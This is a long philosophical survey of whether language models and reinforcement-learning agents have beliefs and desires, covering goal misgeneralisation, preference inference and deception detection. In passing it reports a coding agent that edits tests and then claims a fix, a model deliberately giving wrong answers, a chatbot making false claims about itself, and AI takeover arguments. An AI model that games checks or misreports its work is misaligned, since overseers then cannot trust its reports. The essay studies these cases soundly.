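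MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a simulated world where a player has to reach a target area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target, an optimal player's score for the goal of reaching it fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by luck. The player's score for the best-fitting goal remained high, because it always went to the nearest squares of the target, as if its goal were to reach only those. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may therefore be narrower than the one its designers intended.

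They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. The converse is false, so we can't tell from a high score for a goal about the end of today's task whether there is a more distant goal behind it.

### Any behaviour maximises something

These tests are useless if they allow any goal at all, because any behaviour perfectly maximises a utility function that is 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for anything else. For example, a stone in a field would count as an excellent agent with a desire to lie exactly where it is.

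An observer who chooses a goal after seeing the six moves on the grid can find evidence for a goal in any sequence. There are 4^6, or 4,096, possible sequences, and for each there is a "goal" of making exactly those moves. If the observer waits until the end, picks the goal that fits, and gives it a prior of 0.001, the odds will be about 4 to 1 in its favour, whatever the moves were. If the observer had instead divided the 0.001 equally between all 4,096 goals beforehand, the odds would still be 990 to 1 against the goal that fits, because these goals taken together predict the moves no better than chance. Whoever attributed a desire to Dennett's lectern made the same mistake by choosing the desire to fit what they already knew.

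One solution is to give complicated goals a lower prior. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to measure goals only over things other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They point out that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative, because a rich enough set of utility functions gives any deterministic system the maximum score for its own actions. An observer would have to look at something the text affects, such as the files on a computer or what a reader does next. The score may be misleadingly low if the observer does not think of what the model is aiming at.

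It is also unclear how finely to distinguish goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. They think researchers who look for goals inside a neural network have the same problem, because they must also decide what counts as a separate goal. The calculations also become intractable when several agents interact, as when two mice compete for the same cheese and each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

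Some of their examples are unconvincing. They say that in a grid with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so the test can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret a score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a mouse in this grid scores zero, which is correct because its behaviour gives no evidence that it wants cheese.

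The problem of how finely to distinguish goals is more serious, because observers can never be sure they have listed every goal that matters. But this does not make the tests subjective. Two observers who agree on a list of goals and on what to measure will calculate the same score. If two goals on the list would lead to different actions in some situation, the observers can create that situation and see what happens. For example, a mouse that ignores cheese it can't eat until tomorrow does not simply want to possess cheese.

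### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

All of these methods assume that a system tends to do what promotes its goals, apart from random mistakes, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could discover a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They represent the preferences by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all the person's reasoning, biases and errors, turns R into behaviour. They suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has to work out p and R from that.

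Without further assumptions, an observer can't infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner that turns the reward function into behaviour could ignore it and produce the same behaviour regardless. This is true even if the observer knows everything the person would do, so more observation can't help.

A natural response is to use Occam's razor and choose the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce. Unfortunately, several absurd pairs are very simple:

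- The person wants nothing, and just behaves that way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each of these takes only slightly more space to describe than the behaviour itself. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description. The chess player who wins every game but wants to lose may understand the rules but be so bad at choosing moves that she always picks the one that serves her goal worst.

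Simplicity may be enough for predicting people, since all the pairs above predict the same behaviour, but it is not enough for working out which parts of the behaviour express a preference and which are mistakes. This is why the argument does not also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could divide things up absurdly, for instance by putting the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and having laws that add nothing. They can rely on simplicity to rule out such divisions because they mainly want to predict what will happen, including in experiments they have not done yet.

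A better objection is that the ordinary interpretation of a person might be the simplest. The absurd pairs all contain a description of the person's behaviour, and perhaps the shortest way to describe that is to say what the person wants and how they think. Armstrong and Mindermann have no proof that this is wrong. They argue that the ordinary interpretation must be very complicated, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's judgements change. But human behaviour is very complicated too, so this does not show that a shorter description of it exists. Even if the objection is right, the reversed interpretation will be about as short as the ordinary one.

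Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either, because their answers are more behaviour to interpret. Someone who says that she would exercise more if she were more rational seems to be revealing a preference, but an interpreter who thinks she doesn't want to exercise more can say that she is bad at describing herself.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational and which preferences are likely. Dennett's starting assumption of rationality and Lewis's Principle of Charity are examples. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, no amount of data could make such assumptions unnecessary. The blog post *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that Dennett's observer attributes desires in order to predict behaviour, while someone who hopes to satisfy a person's preferences has to attribute them for a different reason.

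The choice of which goal to attribute to a system matters for arguments about AI takeover, even though two systems that would always behave in the same way are equally dangerous. These arguments often take the goal of a present system and imagine a much more capable system pursuing it. This means keeping R and replacing p with a better planner, so the result depends on which R the observer started with. With a better planner, the chess player who wants to win would go on winning, but the one who wants to lose would start to lose.

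### Two goals that agree in training

Developers know much less than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because they have seen their system act only in training and testing. Two goals may lead to the same actions in training and testing but different ones later.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded.

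Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' test to define goal misgeneralisation formally. It occurs if a system gets little reward in the new situation, but agent hypotheses still predict its behaviour better than device hypotheses do. They checked the definition in a small grid. The probability of being an agent was more than 99.9% for a system that went to where its goal had been during training. It was only about 7% for a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. They acknowledge that this calculation soon becomes impossible in large environments.

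Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, just as one could check whether the thing on the grid goes past A. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how good each position is, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The part that chooses the moves learns from these estimates, but anyone who looked for the agent's goal in the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. An interpretivist can simply say that the agent tends to move right, whereas a representationalist has to decide which part of the system, if any, contains its goal.

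In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for, because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

Sometimes it is unclear which goal an agent should have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered.

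Developers can often prevent goal misgeneralisation if they know which goals to separate. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere in a level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in new levels, without any information about rewards there. In all these experiments, the researchers knew in advance that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level.

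### Why language models are harder to interpret

The observer in these experiments had to discover only what the agent wanted, because what it could perceive was fairly clear. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, having come across it when they looked for clear examples of AI systems deceiving people. They define strategic deception as trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something, so identifying it requires knowing something about the system's beliefs and goals.

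Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so someone who knows two of them can often predict the third. Researchers know roughly what animals want (to eat, escape, fight and mate), so they can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. Dennett's list of basic desires lets them do the same for people. No such list exists for language models, and Smith and colleagues conclude that two of the three, beliefs and desires, are unknown for these models.

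In one test, researchers told a model that the correct answer to a question about viruses would help the user build a biological weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. When Smith and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 3, it frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Given this explanation, the model was more plausibly trying to refuse and follow the single-letter instruction at the same time than trying to deceive the user.

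Researchers could try to establish a model's beliefs first, by asking it questions in a separate conversation. This works only if the beliefs stay the same from one prompt to another. Smith and colleagues gave another Google model, Gemini, the role of a secret agent with a security breach to hide from the President. It answered like a character in a novel, even describing its own posture. In scenarios of this kind, it almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. But when they told it that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, they found it very hard to get it to say anything else. Asking it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that it was not just obeying instructions. They think that its belief had changed, in which case it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

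Training is the most obvious source of evidence about what a language model wants. From the design stance, a reasonable first guess is that chat models will try to be helpful, honest and harmless, because developers train them to be. But Langosco and colleagues rewarded their CoinRun agent only for getting the coin, and it learned to go to the end of the level instead. Smith and colleagues also doubt that we should attribute to a model the desire to do well by the measure its developers used in training.

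Smith and colleagues suggest studying systems that do more than talk. In a conversation, a model's statements are its only actions, so an observer has no other behaviour to check them against. If a coding agent reports that it has repaired an application when it has only edited the tests, an observer can check the files. Even then, the false report might be a habit from training. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door open. One test is whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical. With a coding agent, researchers could vary what they tell it about who will check its work and see whether its report changes.

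## Arguments that language models have beliefs and desires

Several philosophers have argued that language models have beliefs and desires, even if it is hard to find out which ones. Most of them start from the fact that it is useful to treat models as if they do. Some make the constitutive claim that to have beliefs and desires is to be usefully interpretable as having them. Others make only the evidential claim that this usefulness is evidence that models have beliefs and desires.

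### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the view that language models have no beliefs or desires. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Such a technology passes on what people have written without believing or wanting anything. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism.

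An obvious objection to bibliotechnism is that language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think a bibliotechnist can answer it. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because its words descend from words that somebody meant. They call this derivative meaning. A program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another at random might print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it still means something, because its words and grammatical structure come from human writers. A language model also takes its words from human text, and it writes intelligible sentences because the text it learned from was intelligible.

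A bibliotechnist has more trouble explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them without revealing their identity. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although no human writer had used it for him. A model could also draw a picture out of typed characters, name its parts, and use these names to describe it. The things named would not have existed until the model drew them.

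The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the names that language models make up refer to things.
2. If models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, such a name can refer only because of what some human being meant or intended.
3. No human being's intentions explain how these names refer.
4. If models do have intentions, the standard account of human naming explains it: a speaker introduces a name by intending to use it for something.

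Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald defend Premise 3 by considering four groups of people whose intentions might explain how a model's new names refer. The first is the people who rate the model's responses during training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training can make up names too. The second is the developers, who might intend in advance for the names to refer, just as a thermometer's maker can intend for its readings to refer to temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But if one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second team's model could make up names that refer. Users' intentions can't be essential either, because a randomly generated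 prompt might happen to ask for a new name. Lederman and Mahowald consider the last group, readers, the most promising, but they worry that readers could then give meaning to almost anything, such as a frog's croak that sounds like "rain" and comes only on nights before rain.

These replies depend on judgements about strange cases. A bibliotechnist could also say that "Marion Starlight" is shorthand for the descriptions around it, which use existing words with their existing meanings and fit Robespierre no matter who or what put them together. Lederman and Mahowald themselves have some sympathy for another response, which is to deny that the made-up names refer to anything. So the argument should make someone only a little more confident that models have intentions, which is all they claim for it.

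Interpretivism appears in none of the four premises. Like the evidential claim, the argument uses something that intentions would explain as evidence for those intentions, and a representationalist could accept it. Lederman and Mahowald offer interpretivism as a separate reason to expect the same conclusion. Here they use the constitutive claim, though they say only what follows if it is true. On their version, attributing beliefs and desires explains behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate enough, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA would fail this test even if it fooled someone for an hour, because an observer can predict its mistakes better by treating it as a table of stock replies.

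There is no simple way to explain a modern language model's answers without attributing beliefs to it. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, it may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, one could explain this answer from the model's training data and weights, but it is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing beliefs can be useful even when a model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, an observer can predict that it will also say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. If it constantly contradicted itself about Lu, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would stop being useful, and if it did so about everything, it would have no beliefs.

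Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that a model does not have to be conscious or intelligent to have beliefs and desires, and that it does not need a separate internal state for each belief. Many philosophical views imply that spiders and fish have beliefs and desires, but, they add, "few fear superintelligent sardines". The desires in their examples are also very modest, such as a model's intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", which is a goal about how to use a word.

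### Is producing text enough of a way to act?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for having beliefs and desires. For interpretivism, they use Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire in terms of how a system is disposed to act. These definitions are a form of the constitutive claim, which Goldstein and Levinstein test without endorsing.

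They are confident that models represent the world. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. They then trained a second program to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and its error rate was 1.7%. But a system could represent the world very well and still behave too haphazardly to have desires, so an interpretivist also has to look at what models do.

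A chatbot only produces text, which may be too limited a range of actions to show that it is pursuing anything. This adds to the problem Smith and colleagues raised, that an observer has nothing else to check its statements against.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models can do more than produce text. Google's PaLM-E combines a language model with a robotic arm, and when asked for the potato chips on the counter, it can pick them out from other objects. They also think that acting through text is enough for having beliefs and desires, because a person who could act only by typing would still have them, and people already do much of their work in text.

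Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of goal-directed behaviour in text comes from economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither player gets anything. An older version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had previously been the responder. A version based on GPT-4 made the same offers either way, but it asked for less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents.

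This is weak evidence of a goal. A player who wanted as much money as possible would have no obvious reason to ask for less after a turn as the proposer. The earlier part of the conversation might just have influenced the later part, an explanation that Orseau and colleagues would call a device hypothesis.

Coding agents provide much better evidence. They divide a large objective into smaller ones, often write out a plan, and try something else when it fails. As Goldstein and Levinstein say, it is natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to carry out its current plan. They see three complications:

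- The agent's goals come from the user's instructions.
- Each session starts afresh, so the agent doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs.
- Several stages of training, the developer's instructions and the user's prompt all influence what the agent does. Its apparent desires may be a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority.

The first objection is weak, because interpretivism does not restrict where desires come from. An employee can want to finish a report that somebody else told her to write. The second applies only to agents without a memory, and a desire that lasts for an afternoon is still a desire. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because when tendencies conflict, an observer who doesn't know which will prevail can't predict what the agent will do. Goldstein and Levinstein are even more concerned that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour.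 They conclude that it is still an open question whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches the more confident conclusion that almost all the theories it considers allow language-model agents to have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein also expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretivists to answer whether language models have beliefs and desires, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model, while its behaviour offers much less evidence than a human's. This shortage of behavioural evidence is easing as agents take on longer tasks, since an agent that works for days does many things that an interpretation has to fit.

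### Frankish: many beliefs and one desire

The philosopher Keith Frankish adopts Dennett's version of interpretivism, including the constitutive claim, partly because it makes it easier for language models to count as having beliefs and desires. He still concludes, in *What are large language models doing?* (2024), that they have only one desire.

Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. When Frankish described someone who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, ChatGPT recommended Berdychiv. From the design stance, an observer could predict only that ChatGPT would give suitable answers. To predict these particular answers, the observer has to attribute to it the belief that Balzac was married in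 Berdychiv and some idea of what a wedding is. The method isn't perfect, since ChatGPT said Paris in another trial, but Frankish thinks it justifies attributing millions of beliefs to the model.

Desires are harder to attribute to language models than beliefs. People usually speak to inform, warn or persuade somebody. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and Frankish can't see what need a language model would satisfy by informing anyone. A chess computer similarly doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. The simplest desire that makes sense of its moves is a desire to play chess.

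Frankish suggests that a language model likewise wants to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or for answers in verse. On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed that naming Berdychiv was a good move, not because it was trying to tell Frankish anything. Frankish describes such models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

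One could also interpret a model as wanting to predict the next word. Frankish rejects this because the observer would need to attribute very detailed beliefs about sequences of words, and would do no better than by using the design stance. It is harder to explain why we shouldn't interpret people as playing the chat game too. Frankish answers that people do many things besides talking, and that explaining all of this behaviour requires a much wider range of desires.

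This answer suggests that Frankish's conclusion does not extend to coding agents, which do more than talk. When an agent fails to find a file in one folder, its next step of searching a second folder is hard to predict from only a desire to produce cooperative text, but much easier to predict from a desire for the tests to pass.

The argument from needs is also doubtful. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat, which also has no needs, wants to keep things in a certain state. The thermostat's desire comes from its purpose, and a chatbot's purpose could just as well give it a desire to inform people. Frankish can still say that this desire adds nothing to the predictions. If a chatbot can only write, it will probably write the same things whether it wants people to be informed or merely wants to produce informative text. But only the first desire would be a world-directed goal.

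Frankish reports that Dennett approved of this approach, though Dennett died in 2024, before he could read the final version of Frankish's chapter. Dennett's best-known public comments on language models were warnings. In 2023 he called for laws with severe criminal penalties against making "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human beings, which he considered the most dangerous artefacts in human history. These warnings are consistent with attributing beliefs to language models, because Dennett thought that a chess computer could have beliefs without being a person.

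### Evidence of real agency

Christian List, a philosopher who works on agency and free will, accepts the evidential claim but rejects the constitutive one. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he compares the intentional stance to a driving licence. Having a licence is evidence that somebody can drive, but being able to drive does not consist in having one. Similarly, physicists have reason to believe in gravity because it explains so much, but its existence does not consist in its being a good explanation. List thinks that if the best way to explain an AI system is to treat it as an agent, this is good evidence that it really is one.

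One advantage of this view is that whether something is an agent does not depend on how good people are at explaining it in other ways. Suppose that researchers developed tools that made it easy to predict a language model from its internal workings. On the constitutive claim, it might be necessary to say that the model had stopped having beliefs, at least if the attribution has to beat the alternatives. List would have to say only that one piece of evidence had become weaker. (Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the problem will arise, because they expect such explanations to be about as hard to use as explanations of human behaviour from neuroscience.)

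List can also use evidence from inside a model. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times, and representations of space and time that stayed the same when they varied the prompt. This supports attributing beliefs to the models but provides little evidence about whether they have desires.

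List sets a higher standard than Dennett does, requiring the intentional stance to be clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks a chess computer fails this test because it can be described as following a rule that leads from each board position to the next. But the rule is to make whatever move scores best on the computer's objective, and List concedes in a footnote that a description that mentions the objective may not have eliminated the goal. The rule is also no use to an opponent who can't do the calculation, which was Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance. List says that a system could count as an agent if it is so complex that other explanations are infeasible in practice, and a good chess program may meet that standard.

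Many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. List does not think this rules out their being agents, and compares them to a hibernating animal whose agency is temporarily dormant. But an animal that wakes in spring still wants what it wanted in autumn, and it would take separate evidence to show that a language model's desires persist between prompts.

### Minimal cognitive agents

List's position leaves open how much of a mind a language model has. Shevlin (2026) suggests in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps no other mental states.

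Shevlin bases this on a distinction between deep and shallow mental states. A state is deep if having it depends on a particular kind of internal process. For example, some people report that they have no mental imagery, yet they can still work out what an object would look like if it were rotated. Psychologists say that these people do the task without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, so imagery is a deep state, as is nausea. Belief and desire are shallower, because people attribute them on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour. If a colleague buys a lottery ticket every week, we naturally say that she wants to win, without first examining her internal processes.

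One shouldn't believe everything models say about themselves. Anthropic once had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person, and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie. An observer who inferred Claude's beliefs and desires from such statements would predict its behaviour very badly.

Shevlin thinks the case for attributing beliefs to models is fairly straightforward for an interpretivist. Representationalists may disagree, particularly if they think beliefs must have the features that psychologists find in human ones, such as causing discomfort when the evidence contradicts them. Shevlin replies that whether beliefs must have these features depends on what one is trying to study. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cells. A biologist studying vertebrate vision will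 regard the vertebrate kind as essential, but one studying vision in all animals will look for something more general. Similarly, a scientifically useful category may include both human beliefs and the corresponding states of language models. Shevlin thus uses the constitutive claim to describe what interpretivists should say, and something closer to the evidential claim when addressing everyone else.

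Such a broad category risks including chess computers. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, while a language model has belief-like states about almost every subject and can combine them to reach new conclusions. He also suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence and how widely it affects reasoning. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. For example, people with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but many never ask who arranged this or why. Some philosophers think their conviction is halfway between belief and imagination.

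This is a sensible way to think about belief, and desire could have dimensions too, such as how long it lasts and how many situations it affects. Shevlin does not develop this idea, and his evidence that models have broad beliefs does not settle how broad their desires are, because Frankish's chatbot also has beliefs about almost everything but wants only to play the chat game.

### Starting from plain descriptions

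The arguments above all begin with a theory of what beliefs and desires are, or at least with the question of which theory is right. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) instead begins with plain descriptions of what ChatGPT does. One such description is that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Cappelen and Dever regard this as an observation, like observing that a person understands a question.

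They then use assumptions about how mental states are related to infer what else must be true. For instance, a system that answers a question seems to know something, and a system that knows something has beliefs. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with human beings. This argument does not need the constitutive claim or the evidential one, because it does not rely on the predictive success of the attributions.

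Much of their defence answers arguments that language models lack minds. Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the argument that a model is just autocomplete, pointing out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. They also deny that strange mistakes show that a model has no mind. Children make things up and walk away mid-conversation, yet everyone agrees that they have minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

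These replies are good, but they do not show that "ChatGPT understands the question" is an observation. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with earlier work that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to see them as human. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. This may have seemed as plain to many of them as that it understood their questions. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a way to tell which plain descriptions to trust. One obvious test is whether a description helps to predict what the chatbot does next. Using this test would make their argument much more like the other arguments.

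### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the systems that people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining, and quasi-desires work the same way. This view, which Chalmers calls quasi-interpretivism, makes the constitutive claim true of quasi-beliefs by definition and leaves open whether language models have real beliefs.

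Speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires lets people who disagree about the nature of belief discuss what a model will do without first settling that disagreement. An interpretivist and a representationalist can both say that a coding agent has a quasi-desire for the tests to pass, and make the same predictions from it. Dung's argument about human disempowerment doesn't require real desires either. If a very capable system had a lasting quasi-desire for power and acted on it, people would be in just as much danger as if the desire were real.

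Because the terms are stipulated, however, applying them to a language model doesn't show what it has in common with a person. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs.

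ELIZA also shows that the new terms leave some old problems unsolved. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA has beliefs and desires because a simpler explanation predicts its behaviour better. Chalmers could set the same condition for quasi-desires, and ELIZA would then have none. But he would need to say how well an interpretation has to work, and interpretivists have the same difficulty with real desires.

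For some purposes it does matter whether the desires are real. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on one prominent view, whether something can be harmed depends partly on whether it has desires that others can frustrate. If we were told that a coding agent had a quasi-desire to finish its task, we would learn very little about whether shutting it down partway through could wrong it.

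## Whether the attitudes belong to the model, the conversation or the character

Suppose someone asks a chat model to play chess on Monday and, in a new conversation on Tuesday, to write a poem about autumn. An observer can predict many of Monday's moves by attributing to the model a desire to win. On Tuesday the model shows no interest in chess, and the observer can predict it better by attributing to it a desire to write a good poem. The model's apparent desire changed because the user asked for something different. People also play chess one day and write poems the next, but someone who lost badly on Monday may still be going over the game on Tuesday.

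Much smaller changes can have the same effect. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a model may behave very differently if the user rewords a question slightly, which makes it hard to see the model as using many means to pursue one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. Congdon gives more extreme cases. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once, and if the user tells it to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, there is no longer anybody to talk to. Congdon doubts that calling something a belief is useful if a single prompt can reverse it.

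Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is to accept that the model is unstable and say that each session produces a separate agent. Monday's agent wants to win at chess and doesn't care about poetry, while Tuesday's agent cares about poetry and not chess. The model does both difficult tasks well, which is easiest to explain if each agent has a goal while it exists.

The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains what the model says in both sessions. The model may give incompatible answers because it doesn't always say what it believes, in which case the inconsistency is evidence that it lies, not that it has no beliefs.

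These replies sometimes lead to different predictions. Suppose halfway through the chess game, the user says he has had a terrible week and hasn't won a game in months. An agent that wants to win will keep playing its best moves, but one that wants to please him may leave its queen undefended. A defender of separate agents could say that the remark changed the agent's goal. But if they have to say this after every such remark, a constant desire to please becomes the simpler explanation.

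The second reply also makes beliefs harder to identify, because an observer who thinks a model often says what it doesn't believe can't learn much from its answers. And the observer can predict almost nothing from a desire to please without knowing what this user would like, which usually means reading the prompt.

Chalmers answers the objection without choosing between these replies. He thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for a model to have many quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that it lacks them on subjects where it is inconsistent. This is reasonable, since people are inconsistent about some things too. But the core may not contain many desires. Congdon accepts that some preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, persist across conversations, but thinks there are few of them. The desire to win at chess is not in the core, so we still need to know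 what, if anything, had that desire on Monday.

### Weights, hardware and conversations

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates and describes how two interpretivists, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, would choose between them. In their view, an interpreter should look for something whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary.

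One candidate is the model itself, meaning the network's structure and trained weights. Chalmers rejects it because a model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The last reason matters most to an interpretivist. If the same thing played chess and wrote the poem, only very general desires would fit everything it did.

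Another candidate is a copy of the model running on particular hardware. This fits very poorly with how companies run their models. A data centre in New York may produce the first reply in a conversation, one in Texas the second and one in California the third. A single chip may also process many conversations at once, so it could be generating chess moves for one user and a poem for another. An observer interpreting the chip would have to attribute to it both a desire to play chess and a desire to write a poem, and still would not know which one explained its next output.

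Chalmers prefers to attribute the attitudes to what he calls a thread. Each time a user sends a message, some copy of the model receives the conversation so far and continues it. A thread is the series of these copies, each the successor of the one that produced the previous reply. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, gives Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Computers in many places maintain the cart, but it is still one cart, where people can put things and find them later. On this view, the thread wanted to win throughout Monday's game, and its desire ended when the conversation did.

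The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists even that long. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Even if the doctors passed on complete transcripts of their appointments, the patient would still be seeing a different doctor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two copies of a model are much more alike than two doctors, and that a better comparison would be a second doctor who had all the first one's memories and dispositions.

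Beckmann and Butlin add that more than a transcript connects the steps of a conversation. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that it uses when processing later ones. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, processes its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate links to the previous 100. Some of the information these links carry resembles an intention. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to continue the rhyme. Claude ended the second line with "a starving rabbit", and internal activity representing the word "rabbit" had appeared before it began that line.

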